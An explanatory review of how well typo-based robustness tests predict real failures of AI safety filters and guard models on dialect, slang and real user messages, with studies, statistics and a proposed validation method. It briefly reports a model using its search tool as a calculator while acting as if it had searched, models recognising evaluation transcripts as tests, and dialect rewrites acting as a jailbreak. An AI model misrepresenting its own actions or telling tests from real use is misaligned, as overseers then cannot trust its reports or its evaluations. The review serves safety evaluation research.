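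The harmful prompts in Google's tests came from security experts and language models, so the results are weaker evidence of how much real misuse the probes would miss. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of very long ones. Training on long prompts cut the miss rate on very long attacks to 1.3%, and a redesigned probe cut it to 3% without that training. As in David and colleagues' study, no design was best on every test. None of Google's nine test sets isolates typos, so we can't tell from the study whether a typo test would have identified the probes that failed on long prompts.

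## Can a typo test reveal failures on dialect and regional slang?

Typo tests mostly don't reveal failures on dialect and regional slang. In a 2026 audit of image-generator filters, typos left one filter's false alarms unchanged, while rewriting the same prompts in Chicano English nearly tripled them. For two of the three filters, the typo results suggested that the filter would miss more harm in dialect, but it actually caught more.

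One reason a typo test can miss these failures is that dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary and is not a set of errors. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, while "he working" means that he is doing it now. Jamaican English has its own pronouns and marks tense with a separate word before the verb. Speakers of Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, end sentences with particles such as "lah", which softens a remark and signals solidarity. A generator that swaps letters will not produce these features, and a spelling corrector will find no errors in them to fix.

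### How labels came to penalise dialect

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews earlier studies of bias in hate-speech classifiers. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with other tweets. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the training data. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The same year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five.

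Biased labels can also hide the problem from a robustness test. If annotators have marked a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that flags it is scored as correct. The typo version keeps the same label, so a classifier that flags both versions looks accurate and robust.

### Three image filters and five dialects

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen prompts to image generators. They took 2,216 harmful prompts from an existing benchmark and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions. They gave GPT-5.4 a few examples of each of five dialects and had it rewrite every prompt in all five, which produced 23,080 dialect prompts. They excluded any prompt that GPT-5.4 refused to rewrite in one or more of the dialects, so the most graphic requests are under-represented.

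The table shows results for three filters: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The first row shows the share of standard English prompts that each filter flagged. The other rows show the change in percentage points for each dialect.

| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmful | NSFW-T, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | OpenAI, harmful |
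|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | +16.5 | +16.8 | +15.1 | +4.3 | −3.1 |
| Chicano | +4.5 | +28.2 | +7.9 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Singlish | +2.4 | +5.7 | +4.7 | +4.8 | −1.5 |
| Indian | −2.2 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican | +1.6 | −7.5 | +4.4 | +2.7 | −4.6 |

On dialect prompts, NSFW-T mostly raised more false alarms, while OpenAI's service missed more harm. The service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect. Its detection rate was low even in standard English, partly because over a third of the benchmark's "harmful" prompts concern logos, cartoon characters or politics, which a general moderation service has little reason to flag. Still, in Jamaican English it lost about 15% of the detections it had made in standard English. Its detection rate was also 7.7 percentage points lower in Bavarian than in standard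 German, and 2.5 points lower in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

LatentGuard's false alarm rate on harmless prompts more than doubled in African American English, from 3.8% to 8.1%. Kim and colleagues say that it "over-flags" harmful prompts in dialect, but flagging more of them is not an error.

Signal detection theory helps show what went wrong with NSFW-T. Its standard measure of how well a system tells two classes apart is

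d′ = z(share of harmful prompts flagged) − z(share of harmless prompts flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For NSFW-T, d′ is 1.58 in standard English and 1.64 in African American English. The filter therefore tells harmful from harmless about equally well in both, but flags more of everything in African American English. A higher threshold for that dialect would correct this, if the filter knew which dialect it was reading. In Chicano English d′ falls to 0.87, so changing the threshold would not be enough.

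### What the typo control adds

To check whether filters simply react to any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues made a typo version of each prompt to match each dialect version. They used CLIP, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to measure how far each dialect version was from the original prompt. A program then replaced, deleted and swapped random letters in the original, adjusting the number of typos until the misspelt version was equally far from it. They repeated this five times with different random typos.

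The table gives the change in the share of prompts flagged, in percentage points, averaged over the five dialects.

| Filter | Prompts | Typos | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | harmful | −3.5 | +4.6 |
| NSFW-T | harmless | +0.1 | +8.7 |
| LatentGuard | harmful | −2.4 | +5.9 |
| LatentGuard | harmless | +3.5 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI | harmful | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| OpenAI | harmless | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Of the three filters, OpenAI's service lost the least detection to typos, so a developer choosing by that test would pick it. But it was also the only one that caught less harm on average when the text was in dialect.

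The opposite effects make sense because typos damage the words that a filter looks for, while dialect often leaves them intact. NSFW-T gave one prompt about a "grotesque, fleshy monster" a score of 0.77. The African American English version kept both words and scored 0.84, while the version with typos in those words scored 0.13.

The researchers conclude that the filters react to features of dialect, not to unfamiliar text in general. The evidence is strong for NSFW-T, because typos barely changed its false alarms. It is weaker for OpenAI's service, where typos alone accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points lost in Jamaican English and 1.2 of the 3.1 lost in African American English. For LatentGuard, typos caused more false alarms than dialect did.

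The control is also limited, because two texts that are equally far from the original as measured by CLIP may not be equally different from the training data of NSFW-T, which is built on a different language model.

### Is it the dialect or GPT-5.4's version of it?

The dialect prompts are also synthetic perturbations, and GPT-5.4 sometimes changed more than the grammar. One harmless prompt describes a boy doing a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard. In the African American English version, he is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the NSFW-T score rises from 0.05 to 0.92. The filter may have reacted to "sick", which is general slang. The typo control can't rule this out because it adds no new words.

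Kim and colleagues checked the rewrites by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into standard English. An automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of the pairs, and OpenAI's service made the same decision on 98.9%. This is good evidence that the meaning survived. But a translator would probably turn "sick" back into something like "impressive", so the check can't show whether a speaker of the dialect would have written the prompt that way. No native speakers reviewed the prompts, which the researchers say do not represent any community's speech.

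The filters treated Indian English much like standard English. This is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that unfamiliar grammar is not the problem, because they also describe Indian English as keeping standard grammar.

A retraining experiment suggests that a filter's training data affects how it handles dialect. When the researchers trained a filter like NSFW-T on standard English alone, its false-alarm rates in dialect and standard English differed by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the gap shrank to 0.1 points. But GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the filter may have learned GPT-5.4's style instead of the way people write.

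### Singlish from real web forums

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, a test of guard models in Singapore's languages. The researchers built it partly from Singlish comments on local web forums, and used templates to turn some of them into requests to a chatbot. They also had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write Singlish prompts and revise them until a guard system misjudged them. A human reviewer removed prompts that made no sense or did not fit local usage.

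This produced 1,341 examples. Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 of them, and the researchers chose the three language models that agreed best with those labels. The three models labelled the whole set by majority vote. GPT-4o mini then translated the examples into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by translations that language professionals had checked.

The 13 guard systems' scores varied widely. On Singlish, the F1 scores out of 100 were 81.7 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, 54.8 for Llama Guard 3, and 37.8 for Perspective, the toxicity classifier that lost 14 points on NoisyHate's respellings.

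WildGuard, a guard model trained mainly on English, scored 86.1 on English benchmarks and 78.9 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, a drop of about 7 points. Chua and colleagues say that scores fall sharply compared with English benchmarks, and their main example is WildGuard's 39-point drop to 47.3. That example is misleading because 47.3 is an average over all four RabakBench languages, including Tamil, where WildGuard scored 2.3.

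Even those 7 points may not come from dialect. RabakBench has no standard English versions of its examples, so a lower score could also reflect local topics or different definitions of harm. It also includes some prompts because a guard system misclassified them, which makes the test harder than ordinary Singlish, especially for the systems used to find those prompts.

F1 also reveals little about false alarms here because 76.6% of the examples are unsafe. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of

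2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) = 0.867

or 86.7 out of 100, higher than the average score of any of the 13 systems. Yet false alarms are one of the main risks with dialect. Singaporeans say "jump down MRT track", a reference to the city's trains, to express frustration, and most of the guards treated it as a serious risk of self-harm.

### Prompts that native speakers wrote

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) used 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts that native speakers, rather than a machine, wrote in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. The best classifier, trained on part of this collection, had F1 scores between 0.95 and 0.97 on every variety except Moroccan Arabic, where it scored 0.85.

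The researchers suggest that the classifier saw too little Moroccan Arabic in training and that Moroccan vocabulary differs more from the other varieties. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier scored 0.95 on Algerian Arabic, which has only 984 prompts in the collection, compared with 2,393 for Moroccan.

The Algerian and Palestinian scores may be too high, because in both dialects every harmless prompt belongs to the adult-content category and every harmful prompt belongs to another category. A classifier could get these right by recognising the topic, much as David and Fomin's probes could use a prompt's source as a shortcut. The Moroccan prompts are a fairer test because they include both harmful and harmless examples about self-harm, violence and harassment. Syrian Arabic has the same mixture and more than twice as many prompts, and the classifier scored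 0.96 on it.

Sabadin and colleagues, who work partly for a company that builds safety systems, found a larger gap in Hindi written in Latin letters, which is how many people type it. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences. Qwen3Guard 8B, a guard model that covers 119 languages, missed 8.6% of hateful statements without slurs or insults in English and 77.1% in this form of Hindi. Yet it flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi (19.9%) than in English (26.2%), so a test that counted only false alarms would have suggested that the model works better in Hindi.

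A larger guard model did not help with romanised Hindi. In nine of the eleven languages tested, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version, but in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. The test did not include Hindi in its usual script, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from the spelling.

### Weak language ability or harder wording?

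A model may fail on a dialect because it processes the dialect poorly, or because particular requests become harder to judge when reworded in that dialect. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separate these causes for whole languages. They tested models from five companies on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages and collected 1.9 million replies.

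Their method comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the model's strength or weakness in the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

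Suppose α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 1. In English the other terms are zero, so the model responds safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.5, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.7 in another language, the probability drops to σ(0.5), or 62%. Without the prompt-specific term τ it would be 77%, so more than half of the drop comes from this prompt's wording or content in the new language. Researchers can estimate these terms separately only if they test many models on many prompts.

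Zhang and colleagues found that models are not always less safe in languages they handle less well. Of 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 failed most often in English. Sixteen of these were versions of Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Misunderstanding explained little of this gap, since only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed that it had not understood the prompt.

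Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few bad translations had large effects, such as one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a slur specific to the United States.

The same distinction would help interpret the dialect audit. OpenAI's service may perform poorly on Jamaican English in general, or it may fail only when GPT-5.4 replaces a telling word. We can't tell which from the audit's averages, and three filters are too few for this kind of model.

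### Teenagers' slang

Teenage slang can be impossible to detect from spelling because every word may be spelled correctly. For example, "let him cook" can encourage a skilled player or mock a poor one. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 such expressions from games, social media and videos. They asked GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 to explain each one, say how its meaning varied between platforms, and identify any risks.

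The models explained the basic meaning of 58% to 68% of the expressions correctly, but recognised the safety risks of only 33% to 42%. Professional moderators (38%) and parents (35%) did about as well on risks, while 24 users aged 11 to 14 scored 92%. The correct answers came from young people's own interpretations, which partly accounts for the young users' high score. The models saw each expression alone, without a conversation that might have shown whether it was hostile.

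Newer models have replaced all four, and they have probably learned many of these expressions. But teenagers have also invented new ones. A model can't write slang it has never seen, so synthetic slang tests like SORRY-Bench, which used GPT-4 to write its slang, will tend to leave out the newest expressions. Those are the ones a safety system is least likely to understand.

Some coded language is more stable. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos that Chinese platforms had recommended to teenagers. At least 11% used coded terms in their titles, captions or speech, including everyday phrases such as "roller skating". The terms consistently referred to the same harmful behaviours, so a tester could collect them in a list.

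### Is model-written dialect good enough?

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, defend scripted dialect as a controlled substitute for native speakers' own writing. Native speakers who write freely may also change how difficult or sensitive a request is, so the tester can't tell whether the dialect or another change affected the model. To avoid this, Haq and Saldías used a language model to draft short dialect instructions, checked them against linguistic research, and attached them to the same 2,219 prompts. They present the results as evidence about how models react to dialect cues, not about how models treat real speakers.

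Their own experiment used the same instruction in all the African American English prompts, and it included the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". This controlled the wording, but it means the thousands of replies show how models react to one unusual sentence. A different sentence might have given another result.

Haq and Saldías report that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that reduces refusals to nearly zero, but for Gemma 3, the only one of their two models that refused anything, this is true of Singlish and not of African American English. Gemma evaded the task 16 times with the Singlish instruction, 116 times with the African American English one, and 95 times with plain English. It evaded 630 times when the prompts were in standard English and the user said he was Black. Most of these evasions were replies such as a request for the full prompt, not safety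 refusals.

Controlled tests are still useful, because without matched pairs RabakBench can't show how much of a guard's difficulty comes from Singlish itself. Model-written pairs also reveal failures that typos miss, and at least one of those failures resembles what happens with real text. NSFW-T's false alarm rate doubled, from 15.6% to 32.4%, on African American English written by GPT-5.4, and Sap and colleagues found up to a twofold difference on real tweets. The two studies used different systems and tasks, so the similar size may be a coincidence, but the direction is the same.

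There is much less reason to trust model-written dialect to show how much performance a system loses or how systems rank. None of these studies tested the same filter on both model-written and native-written versions of the same prompts. The closest comparison is in Egyptian Arabic. OpenAI's service caught 27.7% of harmful prompts in machine-translated standard Arabic and 25.2% in machine-written Egyptian. On prompts written by native speakers, Zaghouani and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.96 in both varieties. But that classifier had trained on Egyptian prompts from the same collection, so the difference could come just as easily from its training as from who wrote the prompts.

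## How can a perturbation test be made to predict real use?

A developer can make a perturbation test more predictive by adding the errors her own users make, about as often as they make them, and then checking the test's predictions against how the system behaves on real messages. Without that check, she can't know whether the more realistic test predicts any better than the old one. None of the safety studies described so far includes such a check.

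### A validation study, step by step

1. Sample real messages at random, at most one per user, and keep the conversation that led up to each.
2. Have two people independently write a corrected version of each message, changing the spelling, abbreviations and punctuation but not the tone or content.
3. Show other people the original and corrected versions in random order. Ask whether both make the same request and whether each is harmful.
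4. Run the perturbation test on the corrected versions, and write down its forecast of how much each system will lose on the originals.
5. Run all the systems on the originals, several times each.
6. Compare the forecasts with the results.

The original, corrected and synthetic versions of a message have the same topic and author, so if a system's decisions differ between them, the difference should come from the form of the text.

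Forecast and actual losses can be compared in size by subtraction, but comparing how they rank systems takes many systems. If the forecast and actual losses of eight systems have a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.94. With twenty systems and the same correlation, it runs from 0.37 to 0.87.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 decisions flip between the corrected and original messages, and 60 flip between the corrected and synthetic ones. If the two sets of flips were unrelated, about 3 messages would appear in both (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.06). An overlap of 20 would be far more than expected by chance, although the test would still miss 30 of the 50 real flips. Some of the overlap could be borderline messages that flip under any disturbance. Running the unchanged corrected messages a second time shows how many there are.

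### A precedent from OpenAI

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check, though not on typos. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates.

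When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour that allowed a comparison between methods, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of real prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. So even real messages may predict poorly if testers pick them for difficulty.

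The forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, assuming the previous model's rates would continue was about as accurate overall. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the actual rates. A typo test should likewise have to predict real use better than a forecast based on clean scores alone.

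Williams and colleagues made their largest error in forecasting how often a model would use its search tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test setup and the live service, not from the choice of conversations. A developer should therefore test the whole service, including its filters and system prompt.

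Real messages also make a test harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Heavy synthetic typos could still make a test recognisable even when the underlying message is real.

### How many messages does it take?

Suppose typos flip 5% of a system's decisions, 3.5% in one direction and 1.5% in the other, for a net change of 2 percentage points. The standard way to check whether such a change could be chance is McNemar's test, which, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, uses only the pairs that disagree. Auma, Mweu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, used a formula for this test to plan a comparison of two ways to screen cancer patients:

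n = (1.96√f + 0.842√(f − d²))² / d²

Here n is the number of pairs, f is the share that flip, and d is the net change. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a change when there is none. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real change of size d. With f = 0.05 and d = 0.02,

n = (0.4383 + 0.1875)² / 0.0004 ≈ 980

If 5% of decisions flip, detecting a net change of about 2 percentage points takes 980 pairs. About 49 of those pairs would flip, roughly 34 one way and 15 the other. If 10% of decisions flip, detecting the same net change takes 1,960 pairs. Detecting a net change of 1 percentage point when 5% of decisions flip takes about 3,920 pairs.

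Ranking two systems takes more data than measuring one. If two guard models each flip on 5% of messages, and their flips are unrelated, detecting a 2-point difference between their losses takes about 1,960 pairs. The developer also needs separate samples of harmful and harmless messages to measure both missed harm and false alarms.

These figures assume that the messages are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that accounting for related questions can triple the standard error, in which case the study would need nine times as many pairs for the same precision. Messages from one person are related in the same way, so the study samples only one per user.

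Miller also recommends averaging several replies to each prompt to reduce random variation. In his example with 198 questions, using ten replies per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against reducing variation by lowering the temperature, because that changes the behaviour being measured. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that handles paired and clustered comparisons, so the statistics are no longer much of an obstacle.

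### Obstacles to collecting the messages

Privacy is harder to deal with. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. Users who opt out may write differently. That study used automated graders to read the conversations, but a typo study also needs people to read and correct them.

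Outside researchers can use WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to make public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared forecasts from WildChat with private records for five OpenAI models. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, they ranked the models once by each source, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. Forecast rates were typically off by a factor of about three. WildChat is a reasonable place to start, but its forecasts are too inaccurate to judge a 2-point loss.

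Harmful messages are rare. If 1% of messages are harmful and 10% of those contain errors, the developer would have to search 980,000 messages, about the size of WildChat, to find 980 harmful messages with errors. If she searched only messages that a filter had flagged, she would leave out the misspelt harmful messages that the filter missed. She could instead check every flagged message and a random 1% of the rest, counting each harmful message in the 1% sample as 100. That estimate would be unbiased but imprecise, because one more harmful message in the sample would add 100 to it.

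People also disagree about which label is correct. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, a bot sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care. The evaluators judged the response one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss. Researchers can count flips without labels, but they need labels to tell whether a flip made the response worse. The study should keep disputed messages as a separate group, because dropping them would remove many of the borderline cases that flip most easily.

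Corrections can remove meaning, as when "suuuuure" becomes "sure". They can also require guesswork, since a person correcting "how do i make a bmb" has to guess what the writer meant. If two correctors disagree, the message may be ambiguous, and a system that changes its decision hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Slang and dialect are harder because "correcting" them amounts to translation.

Finally, filters change what people write. Roblox users, for example, respelled blocked messages, and a log that begins after moderation leaves out the blocked versions. The developer should record messages before they reach the filter and mark repeated attempts. She should also repeat the study periodically, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models.

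### Weighting errors by how common they are

Even a small sample of corrected messages shows how often users make each kind of error. The developer can combine those frequencies with losses from a larger synthetic test. Suppose N users send one harmful message each, and a share pₖ of the messages contain error type k. If that error lowers a guard model's detection rate by Lₖ, the guard misses an extra N × pₖ × Lₖ messages. Adding up the error types and dividing by N gives

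expected loss = Σ pₖLₖ

Software engineers call the frequencies of inputs in real use an operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible inputs into small cells, then uses the same weighted sum to estimate how often an image classifier will fail.

Here are invented figures for two guard models, with losses in percentage points of detection.

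| Error type | Share of harmful messages | Guard A's loss | Guard B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0 | 0 |
| Typing slips | 20% | 2 | 6 |
| Abbreviations | 12% | 3 | 8 |
| Disguised words | 2% | 40 | 10 |

Guard A's expected loss is 0.20 × 2 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.56 points, and guard B's is 2.36. A test that applies each error to every message and averages the three losses with equal weights gives 15 points for A and 8 for B. The test therefore overstates both losses and ranks B ahead of A, even though A has the lower expected loss.

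The weighted ranking can be wrong if the weights are wrong. If disguised words appeared in more than about 4.7% of harmful messages, B would be the better choice. People sending harmful messages probably disguise words more often than other users do, so the developer can't estimate this share from ordinary traffic. She also needs separate weights for harmless messages to estimate false alarms.

The sum also assumes that each message contains only one type of error. Suppose 8% of messages contain both slips and abbreviations, which leaves 12% with only slips and 4% with only abbreviations. If guard A lost 2 + 3 = 5 points on messages with both, its expected loss would still be 1.56. But it might recognise a misspelt word only when the surrounding words are clear, and lose 20 points when they aren't. Its expected loss would then be

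0.12 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 40 = 2.76

The simple sum can also be too high, because a guard can't miss the same message twice.

Giving each combination of errors its own row solves the problem in principle, but ten error types have 1,024 combinations. It would be easier to copy the whole pattern of errors from one real message onto another. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) does part of this by applying typos, informal spellings and punctuation changes together. It treats altering about 30% of the text as closest to real use, partly because an earlier study found non-standard spellings in about a quarter of the words in text messages. The share was 6.9% in MultiLexNorm's English social media posts, so a realistic rate for one kind of writing may be far too high for another.

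Accurate weights won't help if synthetic errors reduce performance by a different amount than real errors do. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a language model solved 76.5% of maths problems containing human typos and 37% of those with synthetic letter swaps. The list of human typos contained no numbers, so these typos didn't change the quantities in the problems.

A developer without data on her users could take misspellings from Wikipedia edits, as Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues did, but Wikipedia editors and chatbot users may make different errors. Failing that, she can at least choose errors that differ from one another, as Laugros and colleagues did with image corruptions.

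### How realistic are the current tools?

*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a free tool from IBM, offers 68 ways to alter a text. One mixes keyboard slips with common misspellings, phonetic errors and missing spaces, and another uses a language model to rewrite the text with natural human typos. Tran checks that the rule-based edits give identical results each time, which makes it easier to compare studies. The tool doesn't include data on how often each alteration occurs in real text, which is needed for a weighted estimate.

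Tran offers little evidence that the typos are realistic. A language model judged whether edits to only six original texts preserved their meaning, and nobody compared the typos with human ones. In one example, "Which is a chemical change?" becomes "hWahc is a chemical change?" Tran chose the examples because they changed a model's answer, so they may be worse than the tool's usual output. The evidence for MulTypo's typos is stronger, but it consists only of ratings of how natural they look.

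Typos written by a model aren't necessarily realistic. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) prompts Gemini to imitate someone typing quickly by hitting adjacent keys, swapping letters, and adding or removing random characters, which are the same edits a simple typo generator makes.

### Do simulated users predict real ones?

A language model can simulate the whole user, including how they explain a problem, which might make a better test than simulating typos alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study, compared simulated users with real ones. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to name a relevant condition and choose what to do, from staying home to calling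 an ambulance. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

| Who used the chat model | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model read the scenario itself) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation predicted people's success at naming conditions better than the direct test did, but still greatly overestimated it. It also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. If simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, simulated patients' scores across scenarios had no relationship to people's scores.

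The first of these results partly reflects how uniform the simulated patients were. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. When simulated scores are nearly all 0% or 100% and people's scores vary less, even a perfect ranking gives a shallow slope. The slopes are also imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. But this can't explain why the simulation failed to predict who would name the right condition.

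In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the real user's first message described only part of the problem. Typo generators don't reproduce these omissions, which probably mattered more than spelling in this study.

The three chat models are now old, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulated users. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, so the service agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

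A simulator can also represent some groups better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which simulated users had succeeded half the time on average. Among real users, White Americans who spoke standard English succeeded 50.6% of the time, and Black Americans who spoke African American English succeeded 39.4% of the time. The simulation closely matched the first group's average but overestimated the second group's success by about 11 points. The groups differed in more than dialect, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI.

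### What synthetic tests do well without predicting

A synthetic test can help engineers find causes even if it doesn't predict losses in real use. Such a test can change one thing at a time, which let David and colleagues show that typos near the end of a message disturb their probe most. That finding led them to an effective repair. Real messages differ in too many ways at once to show the effect of typo position as clearly.

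Synthetic tests can also show when a change has made a system worse. If a guard model caught 95% of misspelt prompts last month and catches 80% of the same prompts after an update, something has probably gone wrong, even if neither figure matches the rate in real use. The developer should count how many answers changed as well as compare averages, because in one of Tran's tests about fifty of each model's answers changed while accuracy barely moved.

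The third use is testing rare conditions. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million, but a program can create thousands of examples of the condition that might cause it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers can waste effort on inputs that almost never occur. That is a good reason to skip rare inputs on which a failure would be harmless, but one rare failure could matter more than thousands of common ones if it helps someone build a weapon. A developer can account for this by multiplying each term in the weighted sum by the harm that a failure would cause.
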